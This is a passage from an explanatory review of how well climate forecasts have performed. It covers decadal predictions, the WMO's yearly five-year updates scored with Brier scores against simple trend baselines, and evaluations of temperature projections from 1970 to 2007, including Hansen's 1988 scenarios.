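The comparison is also old. The ENSEMBLES models had three runs each, while later systems have 10 to 40. Suckling and Smith asked for larger ensembles and forecasts launched every year, which would make a repeat much more informative. One of their reviewers suggested that dynamic climatology might already capture everything that can be forecast about global temperature. They replied that a single climate model that convincingly beat it would be enough to disprove this.

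### What the simple methods leave out

A method built on past changes assumes that future changes will be similar. If the record warmed by 0.15 °C per decade on average and the world now warms by 0.25 °C per decade, dynamic climatology will be 0.05 °C too cold after five years and 0.10 °C too cold after ten. Holt's method adapts to a new rate, but late, and it makes large errors when a trend stops. Judging from the published averages, its ten-year forecasts for 1948–1967 missed by 0.28 °C on average, twice the error of a no-change forecast. They extended the warming of the early twentieth century into a period when temperatures stayed level.

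Suckling and Smith accept that physics should enable a climate model to predict when the rate will change, and they expect physical models to outperform empirical ones eventually, but they see this as no evidence that today's models already can. They think it reasonable to demand evidence that a model will do better in the coming decades if it does not beat an empirical model on recent ones. Keenlyside, by contrast, thinks the models' ability to reproduce observed climate change justifies using them for policy.

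Combining climate models with simpler methods may work better than choosing one, and weather and seasonal forecasters already combine forecasts. But Fildes and Kourentzes point out that an equal mix of a climate model and a plain trend responds only half as strongly to carbon dioxide as the climate model does, because the trend does not respond at all. This hardly matters for a five-year forecast, since nobody can change the concentration much in five years, but it matters a great deal over longer periods, when the forecast is used to make decisions about emissions.

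The simple methods are also of little use where regional detail matters. Dynamic climatology can give a range for Athens, but it can't predict whether a warm Atlantic will make the next five years there wetter. A climate model can, and its prediction may have skill in the few regions where ocean anomalies persist. For sea surface temperature, the fair comparison is with Hasselmann's model, in which anomalies decay over time, with a trend added.

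El Niño is a harder case for climate models. Green and Armstrong cite a comparison by Halide and Ridd in which one simple statistical model beat all eleven complex ones at forecasting El Niño up to three months ahead, and every model did poorly beyond that. Years later, a test with fair corrections by Risbey and colleagues gave a similar result.

### Machine-learned models

The temperature record alone gives neural networks too little information to learn from. Fildes and Kourentzes's temperature-only network had 11 hidden nodes, and so at least 34 adjustable weights, but fewer than 120 yearly changes to fit them to. It fit past temperatures very well but then forecast a cooling world. Adding emissions as an input gave the network a basis for predicting warming, and that version made the better forecast for 2017.

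Newer systems such as ArchesClimate avoid the shortage by learning from simulated years, but they inherit the errors of the simulated climate. Schmidt notes at the start of a November 2026 post on RealClimate's *AI/ML* page that the field is changing quickly.

A machine-learning model can only be tested fairly on years it hasn't learned from. If it learned from observations up to 2015, say, that leaves only the years since, which contain only a handful of El Niños. A model may forecast three of them well 18 months ahead by luck. Before anyone prefers a learned model to a physical one for forecasts more than a year ahead, it should be compared with the same simple methods on years it has never seen: the fading anomaly for El Niño, and dynamic climatology for global temperature.

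## Forecasts published in advance and what happened

Nobody can tune a published forecast to years that haven't happened yet, so these forecasts avoid most of the doubts about hindcasts. However, the record is short. The Met Office published a decadal forecast in 2007, a German-led group followed in 2008, and the WMO has issued a five-year update every year since 2020. Only two of the seven WMO updates cover periods that have ended.

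### The Met Office forecast of 2007

In its 2007 paper, the Met Office team made two predictions that are easy to check. It forecast that 2014 would be 0.30 °C warmer than 2004, with a 90% range of 0.09 to 0.51 °C. It also forecast that at least half of the years after 2009 would be warmer than 1998, the warmest year on record at the time. The runs started from conditions in June 2005, so the team already knew the temperatures for the first two years when the paper came out.

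In HadCRUT4, the Met Office's later temperature series, 2014 was about 0.13 °C warmer than 2004. NASA's series gives about 0.2 °C. Both values are inside the forecast range but below its centre. A trend of 0.02 °C a year would have given 0.20 °C, which is closer to both values than the centre of the range is. The team had also expected internal variability to hold back the warming for a few years, and it did, with 2008 colder than 2004.

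Whether the second prediction came true depends on the dataset. In HadCRUT4, two of the first five years, 2010 and 2014, were warmer than 1998, and 2015 makes it three of six. In HadCRUT3, which the Met Office used when it made the forecast, no year from 2010 to 2013 was warmer than 1998. In NASA's series, nearly all of them were. HadCRUT3 had few measurements from the Arctic, where the warming was fastest, so it probably understated temperatures in the later years.

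A trend line would have led to much the same prediction. A strong El Niño had put 1998 a little under 0.2 °C above the line. Rising at 0.02 °C a year, the line would reach the 1998 level after about nine years. From then on, about half of all years should be warmer than 1998, and the share should keep growing.

### A forecast pause and a bet

In May 2008 Noel Keenlyside and several colleagues forecast in *Nature* that global temperature might not rise over the next decade. They had started their model from observed sea surface temperatures alone. They predicted that the Atlantic overturning circulation would weaken towards its long-term average, that the North Atlantic, Europe and North America would cool slightly, and that these changes would temporarily offset greenhouse warming.

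Within days, climate scientists from the blog RealClimate, including Stefan Rahmstorf and Michael Mann, offered to bet against the forecast by Keenlyside's team. They proposed two bets of €2,500 each. Keenlyside's team would win the first if the ten years to late 2010 were no warmer than the ten years to late 2004, and the second if the ten years to late 2015 were no warmer than that same earlier period. A large volcanic eruption that cooled the climate would cancel the bets. Keenlyside's team didn't accept.

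They would have lost both bets. In HadCRUT4, the first period was about 0.10 °C warmer than the reference decade, and the second was about 0.13 °C warmer. A trend of 0.02 °C a year implies warming of about 0.12 °C and 0.22 °C. The trend was therefore nearly right for the first period but 0.09 °C too warm for the second, while a forecast of no change was 0.13 °C too cold for the second. Warming did slow in those years, but by less than forecast.

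The first period is a weak test of forecasting because seven and a half of its ten years had passed when the paper appeared. The Atlantic part of the forecast was more accurate than the global part. According to the WMO's *Global Annual to Decadal Climate Update* for 2021–2025, the overturning circulation weakened after 2005, and the subpolar North Atlantic cooled to a record minimum in about 2015. But Europe did not cool. The team seems to have predicted the ocean changes with some success but overestimated how far their effect would spread.

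### The first joint forecast

In 2010 the Met Office started an informal exchange that led to the first published decadal forecast from several initialised models. The researchers called the forecast experimental because nobody knew how skilful the combined system was.

One year of the forecasts, 2011, could already be checked. The forecast temperature map for that year had a correlation of 0.62 with the observed map, against 0.31 for uninitialised projections, which do not start from observed conditions. The forecast correctly showed a La Niña in the Pacific and a warm North Atlantic. That La Niña was already strong at the end of 2010, so the models mainly had to maintain it for a few months. Beyond the first four years, starting from observed conditions made little difference to the forecasts in most regions.

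For the longer term, the group gave each year from 2013 onwards a 50% chance of breaking the temperature record that stood when the forecast was made, provided no large volcano erupted. The year 2013 did not break it. The year 2014 narrowly did in some datasets and just missed in others, and every year from 2015 to 2021 was far above it. Seven or eight of the nine years therefore broke the record, depending on the dataset.

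A forecast of 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens, so the score can't show whether this forecast was good. Calibration is more informative. If years were independent and the true chance were 50%, seven or more successes in nine would happen about 9% of the time, and eight or more about 2%. Neighbouring years are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than those figures suggest. A constant 50% was also a strange forecast, because the chance of beating a given record rises as the climate warms. If the record year is 0.1 °C above a trend line that rises by 0.02 °C a year, and single years scatter around the line by 0.1 °C, the chance that a given year beats the record is 50% after five years and 84% after ten.

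The group also predicted, with large uncertainty, that the eastern tropical Pacific would warm by about 0.5 °C over the decade. Instead, La Niña conditions returned in three consecutive winters from 2020, and that part of the ocean ended up cooler than average.

### One year ahead, 2000 to 2012

The Met Office has a longer record of forecasting the coming year's global temperature. It published these forecasts with the University of East Anglia every winter from 2000. The forecasters first used statistical regressions and later combined them with climate-model runs, so the record is only partly a test of climate models.

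A Met Office team compared the forecasts for 2000–2010 with the observations. The correlation was 0.74 and the typical (root mean square) error 0.07 °C, and the forecasts were on average 0.06 °C too warm. Most of the error was therefore a constant offset. Removing it leaves

$$\sqrt{0.07^2 - 0.06^2} \approx 0.04\ \text{°C}$$

which is small compared with the usual scatter of 0.1 °C.

It is debatable whether the forecasters deserve credit for the 0.04 °C error, since nobody could have subtracted the bias in advance. Repeating the previous year's temperature would have given an error of about 0.08 °C and a correlation of about 0.5 over the same years, calculated from HadCRUT4. The forecasts as published were hardly more accurate than this method, though they were better at telling warm years from cool ones. Some of the bias may come from errors in the observations. HadCRUT4 puts 2007 nearly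 0.1 °C higher than HadCRUT3 did, a correction larger than the bias.

The best-known miss was the Met Office's forecast for 2007. In January of that year, it forecast a global temperature 0.54 °C above the 1961–1990 average and gave a 60% chance that 2007 would equal or beat the 1998 record. A La Niña developed during the year, and the temperature was 0.40 °C above the average. The forecast for 2012 was much more accurate. It predicted 0.48 °C, with a range of 0.34 to 0.62 °C, and the outcome was about 0.45 °C.

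Eleven years is a small sample even for yearly forecasts. A correlation of 0.74 from 11 independent cases is compatible with a true value between about 0.25 and 0.93.

### The check of the 2016–2020 forecast

In its update for 2021–2025, the WMO checked a forecast that modelling centres made at the end of 2015 for the 2016–2020 average. The forecasters correctly predicted the broad temperature pattern, with a very warm Arctic and Eurasia, more warming over land than ocean, and a relatively cool northern North Atlantic and Southern Ocean. They predicted too little warming in the Arctic and missed cooler conditions in Canada, the eastern Pacific and parts of the Indian Ocean.

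The rainfall forecast was right about the extra rain in central Africa and across much of Eurasia. It was also right that southern Africa, north-east Brazil and the south of North America would be drier than usual. It missed the dry years in western Canada, Australia and western Europe.

Air pressure was the clearest failure. The forecast often got the sign of the change right, but the changes were too small, and the observations fell outside the 90% range of the runs in most regions ("many" regions, according to Hermanson and colleagues, who describe the same check). Averaging an ensemble smooths out fluctuations that the real climate still has, so small changes in the average are not a fault in themselves. But about 90% of the observations should still fall inside the 90% range. The signal-to-noise problem doesn't explain the failure either, because that should also be true of runs with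 too weak a signal but realistic total variability.

The WMO compared maps and did not score the forecast against a benchmark. The maps show departures from the 1971–2000 average, so a forecaster who knew only the warming trend would also have predicted warming almost everywhere, with the most in the Arctic. Hermanson and colleagues call the evaluation simple and say it gives only an indication of performance.

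The WMO found a similar pattern in the one-year forecast for 2020. The model runs correctly predicted whether several regions would be wetter or drier than usual, including a wetter Sahel, India and East Africa, but in most regions the observed rainfall fell outside the range of the runs.

### The WMO's yearly updates

The later updates give probabilities for events that anyone can check. The three most useful are the probabilities that a single year will be more than 1.5 °C warmer than 1850–1900, that the five-year average will be above the same level, and that at least one of the five years will set a new record. The first gets most of the attention because governments agreed in Paris in 2015 to try to limit long-term warming to 1.5 °C. A single year above 1.5 °C does not break that limit, which refers to averages over decades.

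The first forecast in the series, the WMO's *New climate predictions assess global temperatures in coming five years* (2020), gave about a 20% chance of a year above 1.5 °C and a 70% chance of at least one month above it. Many months in 2023 and 2024 exceeded that level. The second edition raised the chance for a year to 40% in its summary and 44% in its main text. The WMO (2022) then raised it to 48%, even though La Niña was holding temperatures down at the time.

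By May 2023 the La Niña had ended. The WMO's *Global temperatures set to reach new records in next five years* (2023) forecast that an El Niño would develop within months and have its main effect on global temperature in 2024. The El Niño came and 2024 was the warmest year on record, though 2023 had already been much warmer than almost anyone expected. The forecast chance of a year above 1.5 °C rose to 66% in the 2023 edition, 80% in the WMO's *Global temperature is likely to exceed 1.5°C above pre-industrial level temporarily* (2024), 86% in WMO (2025) and 91% in the latest edition, the WMO's *New report suggests more global temperature records ahead* (2026).

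These are the forecasts, with the year to beat in brackets after each chance of a new record:

| Period | 90% range for each year (°C) | A year above 1.5 °C | Five-year mean above 1.5 °C | New record | Outcome by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020–2024 | 0.91–1.59 | 20% | 3% | not in the release | Year above: yes. Mean: no |
| 2021–2025 | 0.9–1.8 | 40% | 10% | 90% (2016) | Year above: yes. Mean: no. Record: yes |
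| 2022–2026 | 1.1–1.7 | 48% | 10% | 93% (2016) | Year above: yes. Mean: no. Record: yes |
| 2023–2027 | 1.1–1.8 | 66% | 32% | 98% (2016) | Year above: yes. Mean: open. Record: yes |
| 2024–2028 | 1.1–1.9 | 80% | 47% | 86% (2023) | Year above: yes. Mean: open. Record: yes |
| 2025–2029 | 1.2–1.9 | 86% | 70% | 80% (2024) | Year above: almost certain. Others: open |
| 2026–2030 | 1.3–1.9 | 91% | 75% | 86% (2024) | Year above: almost certain. Others: open |

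Observed temperatures were about 1.2 °C above the 1850–1900 average in 2020, 1.1 °C in 2021, 1.15 °C in 2022, 1.45 °C in 2023 and 1.55 °C in 2024. For 2025, the WMO (2026) announced 1.44 ± 0.13 °C in January, and its *State of the Global Climate 2025* (2026) revised this to 1.43 °C in March.

The 2021–2025 edition is the most complete test so far. All five years fell inside the forecast range of 0.9 to 1.8 °C. Their average was 1.34 °C, almost exactly the middle of that range and well below 1.5 °C. 2023, 2024 and 2025 were all warmer than 2016.

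All the finished years also fell inside the ranges of the other editions, and 2026 is on track to do the same. The year closest to a limit was 2024, at 0.04 °C below the top of the 2020 edition's range. The forecasts succeeded about 25 times out of 25, but they cover only seven different years. If the ranges are well calibrated, seven independent years would all fall inside them 48% of the time, so this record can't show whether the ranges are right or too wide.

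### Brier scores

For the 40% chance of a year above 1.5 °C, which happened, the Brier score is $(0.40-1)^2 = 0.36$. For the 10% chance that the five-year mean would be above it, which didn't happen, it is $0.10^2 = 0.01$. The table has a score for each event that is already settled:

| Period | A year above 1.5 °C | Five-year mean above 1.5 °C | New record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020–2024 | 0.64 | 0.001 | – |
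| 2021–2025 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2022–2026 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 2023–2027 | 0.12 | open | 0.0004 |
| 2024–2028 | 0.04 | open | 0.02 |

(The 2022–2026 mean counts as settled because 2026 would have to reach about 1.9 °C to lift it above 1.5 °C, and the first nine months averaged 1.47 °C.)

The scores for new records look excellent, but the event was easy to predict. Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2020 had used only a trend line that stood at 1.2 °C and rose by 0.02 °C a year, with a scatter of 0.1 °C for single years. The record of 2016 was about 1.3 °C. The chance that at least one of the next five years would beat it comes to

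$$1 - (0.79 \times 0.73 \times 0.66 \times 0.58 \times 0.50) \approx 89\%$$

where each factor is the chance that one of the years stays below the record. The WMO's models gave 90%.

The WMO also gave an 80% chance that 2021–2025 would be warmer on average than 2016–2020, and it was. A simple trend calculation gives between 87% and 94% for such a comparison, so the models were slightly less confident and scored slightly worse.

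The models scored much better than the same trend line at forecasting a year above 1.5 °C. The trend line puts the expected temperature at only 1.30 °C in 2025, so a year above 1.5 °C would have to depart from it by at least twice the usual scatter. That gives a chance of about 5% over the five years, and the trend line's Brier score is 0.90, against 0.36 for the models. The ignorance score also favours the models, at 1.3 bits against 4.3. If 2024 had been slightly cooler and stayed below 1.5 °C, the trend line would have had the better Brier score, 0.003 against 0.16.

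This is the best result for climate models in the published record, but it's unclear how much of it is due to the models' physics. The range of 0.9 to 1.8 °C is very wide, whereas a trend line with a scatter of 0.1 °C would put nine years in ten less than 0.2 °C from the line. A wide ensemble gives more probability to surprises of every kind, including ones the models did not usefully foresee. Ho and colleagues found that Met Office hindcasts spread out too much at long lead times, and an ensemble with that fault would look good in any period that contained a surprise. A simple method with a wider, more realistic range would also have done better than 5%.

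### Why one year decides so much

The forecast periods of the first five editions all include 2024, which was the first year above 1.5 °C in each period. That year was also enough on its own to settle the four forecasts of a new record, so it decided nine of the twelve settled forecasts of single years and averages in the table above.

If the five forecasts of a year above 1.5 °C had been independent, the chance that all five events would happen is

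$$0.20 \times 0.40 \times 0.48 \times 0.66 \times 0.80 \approx 2\%$$

That would be quite strong evidence that the WMO's probabilities were too low, but the five forecasts were about the same year, and the earliest gave a 20% chance that covered that year and four cooler ones. Events with a 20% or 40% chance happen too often for us to conclude much from one.

The evidence is fragile because the average Brier score depends heavily on the temperature of a single year, 2024. Over the five editions, the average for this event is 0.29, a little worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. If 2024 had been 0.06 °C cooler, at 1.49 °C, the 2020–2024 and 2021–2025 periods would have ended without a year above 1.5 °C, and their scores would have been 0.04 and 0.16. The year 2026 would presumably have exceeded 1.5 °C, leaving the other three scores unchanged. The average would then have been 0.13,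 about half the score from always forecasting 50%. The margin of error for 2024 is 0.13 °C, more than twice the 0.06 °C difference assumed here.

The scores also improve steadily from one edition to the next, from 0.64 to 0.04, because the world got warmer and the target year came closer, not because forecasting improved. When the WMO published the 80% forecast in June 2024, average warming over the previous twelve months was already 1.63 °C in the data of Copernicus, the European Union's climate service. The model runs had started at the end of 2023, so they did not include data from the spring. The monthly figures available by June could have justified a probability above 80%.

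In 2018, Met Office researchers and their colleagues gave a 10% chance of a year above 1.5 °C in 2017–2021. No year came close, so the forecast's Brier score is 0.01. This is one of the few forecasts whose outcome did not depend on 2024. The WMO repeated the 10% figure in 2022 and 2023, but its 2024 release gives 20% for the same years without explanation. Only the figure published before the outcome counts toward a track record, so the original documents are worth keeping.

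### The uncertain starting line

The models forecast how far temperatures will depart from a recent average, and the forecasters then add the estimated warming between 1850–1900 and that recent period. In the 2021 edition the recent period was 1981–2010 and the added warming was 0.68 °C, so a year above 1.5 °C meant a year more than 0.82 °C above the 1981–2010 average. An estimate of 0.75 °C would have lowered that threshold to 0.75 °C, and the 40% chance could have been 65%. An estimate of 0.61 °C would have raised the threshold to 0.89 °C, and the chance could have been 25%.

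The same choice affects the outcome. A year at 1.55 °C is about 0.87 °C above the 1981–2010 average if the gap is 0.68 °C. Adding the other possible gaps to that 0.87 °C gives the following:

| Warming from 1850–1900 to 1981–2010 | Chance of a year above 1.5 °C in 2021–2025 | Temperature of 2024 | Did it happen? | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.61 °C | 25% | 1.48 °C | No | 0.06 |
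| 0.68 °C | 40% | 1.55 °C | Yes | 0.36 |
| 0.75 °C | 65% | 1.62 °C | Yes | 0.12 |

The forecast scores worst with the official value. With either alternative, the same model runs would have looked good, in one case because the event did not happen and in the other because the runs had indicated it was likely. Better models can't remove this uncertainty, because it comes from the nineteenth-century records.

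The 2025 edition still has this problem. It uses 1991–2020 as the recent period and adds 0.88 °C, but the WMO notes that the true value could be as low as 0.72 °C or as high as 0.99 °C. With the lowest value, 2024 was only about 1.39 °C above 1850–1900. Forecasts of a new record mostly avoid this problem because they compare one recent year with another, but they are usually too easy to be a good test, as the trend-line calculation showed. A better track record would use forecasts of the five-year average relative to 1991–2020, each with a full probability distribution.

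### Other forecasts in the updates

Some forecasts for the Atlantic did well. From 2015 to 2020, the index of Atlantic multidecadal variability was near zero or negative, so a forecast that assumed no change would have been for a cool or average North Atlantic. The 2021 edition, however, gave a 77% chance that the index would be positive on average over 2021–2025. According to the 2025 edition, it was positive every year from 2021 to 2024. Correctly forecasting a change is stronger evidence of skill than correctly forecasting continued warming, but this is one event, and a random guess had an even chance of being right.

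The forecasters also expected more tropical storms than usual in the Atlantic, and they were right. About 17 named storms formed each year in 2021–2025, compared with 12 in 1981–2010. But the average for 2016–2020 was even higher, so a forecast of no change from those years would also have been right.

The Sahel forecasts also don't show skill beyond persistence. Every edition has predicted wetter conditions there, and 2020–2024 was wetter than average, but the five years before the first edition were also wet. To show that skill, the models would have to predict the end of the wet period, or at least keep forecasting wet conditions after a dry year and turn out to be right.

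The 2020 edition forecast drier conditions in northern and eastern South America for 2020–2024, but the dry areas were mainly in the centre and south. It also expected almost every region except parts of the southern oceans to be warmer than in 1981–2010. Most regions were, but the eastern tropical Pacific was a large exception because of the three La Niña winters. In 2021 the WMO expected the La Niña of the time to decline, with only low to medium confidence. It had too few observations to evaluate the skill of its forecasts of the overturning circulation.

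### The forecast for 2026–2030

In its May 2026 update, the WMO gave a 91% chance of a year above 1.5 °C by 2030, a 75% chance that the five-year average will be above it, and an 86% chance of a year warmer than 2024. It gave less than a 1% chance of any year above 2 °C. Leon Hermanson, who led the report, said that an El Niño predicted for the end of 2026 made 2027 more likely to be the next record year.

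The El Niño arrived, strengthened from April–June onward and reached exceptional intensity by August–October, according to the WMO's *El Niño/La Niña Update (November 2026)* (2026), which gives it a nearly 100% chance of lasting through January–March 2027. The WMO calls it the strongest since modern records began in 1950, according to Xinhua's *Record-breaking El Nino set to continue until at least March 2027* (2026). But the US weather and ocean agency NOAA says it falls short of the record, according to Inquisitr's *El Niño is strongest on record, WMO says* (2026).

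This forecast was successful, but it was made only about half a year ahead, and the Pacific was already warming when the WMO published it. The forecast issued a year earlier is more relevant to predictions over several years. In May 2025 the WMO expected mixed or mainly neutral conditions in the tropical Pacific over 2025–2029, with a 55% chance that the five-year average there would be above normal. Hardly anything in that forecast pointed to an El Niño of record strength about 18 months later, which is unsurprising because El Niño forecasts lose most of their skill well before 18 months. The yearly range is wide because it has to cover such events, and the models can't predict when they will occur.

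Global temperature has risen sharply since the summer. The average for January to September was 1.47 °C above the 1850–1900 average (WMO, *State of the Climate Update for COP31*, 2026). October reached 1.75 °C, and Copernicus put the chance that the whole year will exceed 1.5 °C at more than 99% (潘, *1.5摄氏度升温阈值99%被突破，厄尔尼诺还将推高全球气温*, November 2026). November was about 2.05 °C above the baseline (Dixon, *UN Issues Stark 2027 Warning Over Record El Niño*, 2026).

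If December is like November, 2026 will average roughly 1.59 °C, from nine months at 1.47 °C, one at 1.75 °C and two at 2.05 °C. The Copernicus figures tend to be slightly warmer than the WMO's average of several datasets, so about 1.58 °C is more realistic, which would be a little above 2024. In early November, with data only up to September, the WMO's *State of the climate in 2026 gives new meaning* (2026) said only that 2026 would be one of the four warmest years. The last two editions gave a chance of a new record, and whether one has occurred could therefore be known within weeks, before 2027 begins.

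The next forecasts to check are those for five-year averages. If 2026 ends at 1.58 °C, the 2023–2027 average will exceed 1.5 °C as long as 2027 is above about 1.49 °C, which the El Niño makes very likely. In 2023 the WMO gave this a 32% chance, so the forecast's Brier score would be 0.46 if it happens. The WMO gave the 2024–2028 average a 47% chance of exceeding 1.5 °C, and 2027 and 2028 would need to average only 1.47 °C for that to happen. These outcomes would suggest that the earlier editions underestimated warming, but the two periods share four of their five years, so the heat of 2024 and 2026 counts in both.

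The year 2027 will be a harder test of the upper end of the latest range, 1.3 to 1.9 °C. 潘 reported an estimate that an El Niño of this strength could add another 0.1 to 0.2 °C to global temperature, which would put 2027 at around 1.7 or 1.8 °C, still within the range. For 2027 to exceed 2 °C, the whole year would need to be nearly as warm as November 2026. If that happened, a 1% forecast of a year above 2 °C would lose 6.6 bits, more than the 2021–2025 edition lost on its three main forecasts combined.

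## Projections from 1970 to 2007 compared with later warming

Projections are much older than initialised predictions. The first to give temperatures for future years date from 1970, and some can now be compared with forty years or more of observations. These comparisons can't test forecasts of the ocean's slow swings, but they do test the warming trend, which accounts for most of the skill in forecasting global temperature several years ahead.

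### Seventeen projections

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, searched for papers that gave both a series of future global temperatures and the forcings behind it, including at least carbon dioxide. They found 14 projections in 11 papers and added the main projections of the first three IPCC reports (1990, 1995 and 2001), for a total of 17. They compared each with five temperature datasets, from the year of publication to 2017 or the projection's final year.

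A projection counted as consistent with observations if the 95% range for the difference between the projected and observed trends included zero. Ten of the 17 projections met this test. Four projected faster warming than was observed, including two of the three scenarios that the NASA scientist James Hansen published in 1988, and three projected slower warming.

They also gave each projection a skill score against a forecast of no change. Since both the projection and the observations enter as straight lines, the score comes to roughly

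$$S \approx 1 - \frac{|b_{\text{model}} - b_{\text{obs}}|}{|b_{\text{obs}}|}$$

where each $b$ is a warming rate. A projection that warms 30% too fast or too slowly scores about 0.7, and one that warms twice as fast as the real world scores 0, the same as no change. The average was 0.69, so a typical projection had the rate wrong by about 30%. (This score uses plain errors. On the squared scale of the mean square skill score, 0.69 would be about 0.90.)

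### Warming per unit of forcing

A projection can miss because the model responds wrongly to greenhouse gases, or because the modeller assumed the wrong amount of gas. Hausfather and colleagues wanted to test the model's response on its own, since nobody expects a physicist to foresee a treaty or an economic collapse. In eight of the 17 projections, the assumed forcing grew significantly faster or slower than the real one. They therefore calculated the warming per unit of forcing:

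$$\mathrm{TCR}_{\text{implied}} = F_{2\times}\,\frac{\Delta T}{\Delta F_{\text{anthro}}}$$

Here $\Delta T/\Delta F_{\text{anthro}}$ is the slope of a line fitted to temperature against human-caused forcing, and $F_{2\times}$ is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which they set at 3.7 watts per square metre. The result is an estimate of the transient climate response (TCR), the warming when a steadily rising carbon dioxide concentration has doubled. If a model warms by 0.6 °C while its forcing grows by 1.2 watts per square metre, its implied response is 3.7 × 0.6/1.2 = 1.85 °C. To estimate the real-world response, they used 1,000 possible histories of the forcing, because nobody knows exactly how much aerosols have cooled the planet.

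By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. Five that had failed on temperature now passed, and one that had passed now failed.

The average skill score was still 0.69 after the adjustment. The adjustment greatly raised the scores of Hansen's two warmer scenarios and the 1990 IPCC projection, but it lowered those of several projections from the 1970s. It also widened the margins of error. The score of a 1970 projection by Syukuro Manabe ranged from 0.57 to 0.99 on temperature and from −0.11 to 0.94 on temperature per unit of forcing. The wider margins reflect how uncertain the real forcing is, and they make the second test easier for some projections to pass.

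### Hansen's three scenarios

*Global climate changes as forecast by Goddard Institute for Space Studies three-dimensional model* (Hansen, Fung and colleagues, 1988) used a model with a grid of 8 by 10 degrees, so a cell near the equator was about 900 by 1,100 kilometres. The model's ocean moved heat sideways at fixed rates and downwards by diffusion. It couldn't produce an El Niño or a change in the Atlantic circulation, so the model could only project the response to forcing.

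Hansen's team ran the model with three paths for carbon dioxide, methane, nitrous oxide and the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then used in refrigerators and spray cans. They expected Scenario A to end up too high, and called Scenario B "perhaps the most plausible of the three". Scenario C assumed drastic cuts, with almost no growth in forcing after 2000. B and C also included a hypothetical volcanic eruption in 1995.

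The trends from 1984 to 2017 come from Gavin Schmidt's *30 years after Hansen's testimony* (2018), and the trends to 2025 come from RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, last updated in January 2026. The scores cover 1988 to 2017 and come from Hausfather and colleagues.

| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C | Observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growth of forcing compared with the real one | +97% | +27% | about −40% | – |
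| Trend 1984–2017 (°C per decade) | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.19 to 0.21 |
| Trend 1984–2025 (°C per decade) | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Skill score, temperature | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.66 | – |
| Skill score, warming per unit of forcing | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.28 | – |

Scenario C matched observed temperatures best of the three scenarios up to 2017. Its forcing was far lower than what occurred, but the model was too sensitive, and the two errors nearly cancelled. With eight more years of data, the observed trend is slightly closer to Scenario B than to Scenario C.

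Scenario B projected warming about 54% faster than was observed from 1988 to 2017. The excess has at least three causes. First, the scenario's forcing grew 27% too fast, mostly because of methane and CFCs. Hansen's team designed the scenarios in 1983, before governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 leaves an excess of about 21%. Second, the model's figures are for air temperature everywhere, while the observations use water temperature over the sea, which rises a little more slowly. Hausfather and colleagues estimate this difference at about 7%, which reduces the excess to about 13%. Third, the rest is consistent with the model being too sensitive. Its long-run warming for doubled carbon dioxide was 4.2 °C, while today's best estimate is about 3 °C.

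Schmidt made a quicker version of the same correction, reducing Scenario B's trend by 20–30% to get 0.20 to 0.22 °C per decade, very close to the observations. But if the forcing is 20–30% too high, the trend should be divided by 1.2 to 1.3, which gives 0.22 to 0.23 °C per decade. That is still close, though a little too warm for the period to 2017.

The adjustment gives inconsistent results across the three scenarios. The same model should respond to forcing in the same way in each, but the figures in the table imply that it warmed about 21% too much per unit of forcing in B and about 19% too little in A. The ocean takes time to warm, so when forcing rises very fast, as in A, the temperature lags further behind. In C, the forcing levels off while the ocean is still warming in response to earlier increases, so the temperature keeps rising while the forcing it is divided by barely increases.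 Hausfather and colleagues acknowledge both effects and say that the method works when the assumed forcing grows at roughly the real rate, which it did in most of the 17 projections.

### A forecast with a condition attached

The adjusted result is a conditional forecast of how much the world will warm if forcing grows by a given amount. An unconditional forecast of temperature also has to get the forcing right. Hausfather and colleagues reply to critics of Hansen that modellers offer several scenarios because they can't predict emissions. A reader of Schmidt's blog compared this to a doctor who tells a patient the risks of smoking no packs, one pack or two packs a day, and who isn't wrong if the patient then smokes one and a half.

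This seems right for a government deciding what to do about emissions, since it controls the condition. It's less helpful to an engineer in 1988 who wanted to know the temperature in 2017. She would have used Scenario B, which projected 54% too much warming. The condition can also excuse a fairly large error in a model, because the real forcing is so uncertain.

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. argued for the unconditional reading in 2008 and again under Schmidt's *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019). He wrote that Hansen's forecast "overshot the mark" and that successive IPCC projections couldn't all be right because they disagreed with one another. His second point is a good one. The IPCC projected warming of about 0.28 °C per decade in 1990 and 0.13 °C in 1995, and both projections count as consistent with an observed trend of about 0.19 °C.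 A test that accepts both, even though one warms twice as fast as the other, can reject a model that shows no warming but can't identify a good one.

### Right answers from cancelling errors

J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection was the one that passed before the adjustment but failed after it. It scored 0.91 on temperature, the highest of the 1970s projections, but 0.41 on warming per unit of forcing.

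Mitchell and several others at the time assumed that the air warms to its final temperature with no delay while the ocean takes up heat, which makes a model project too much warming. They also counted only carbon dioxide and not methane or other greenhouse gases, which makes a model project too little. The climate researcher Nic Lewis, commenting on a critique by the economist Ross McKitrick (2020), estimated that total forcing has grown more than 50% faster since 1970 than forcing from carbon dioxide alone.

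A rough calculation shows how far the two errors cancel. One of these early models had a sensitivity of 2.3 °C, applied without delay. If the true transient response is 1.8 °C, the middle of the IPCC's likely range of 1.4 to 2.2 °C, the model warms 28% too much per unit of forcing. But if it includes only two thirds of the real forcing, it warms by 1.28 × 0.67 = 0.85 of the right amount, so two errors of about 30% leave an error of 15%. Most of the 1970s projections also assumed that carbon dioxide would rise faster than it did, which offsets part of the remaining error.

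The most accurate early projection may have been little more than a multiplication. According to Carbon Brief's *How well have climate models projected global warming?*, John Sawyer of the Met Office expected carbon dioxide to rise by 25% between 1969 and 2000 and the world to warm by 0.6 °C, which is 25% of his sensitivity of 2.4 °C. Warming from carbon dioxide follows the logarithm of its concentration, which would have given 0.77 °C, and the concentration rose by only about 14%. Sawyer's projection scored 0.83 on both measures, which Schmidt, a co-author of the 2020 comparison, calls "somewhat fortuitous".

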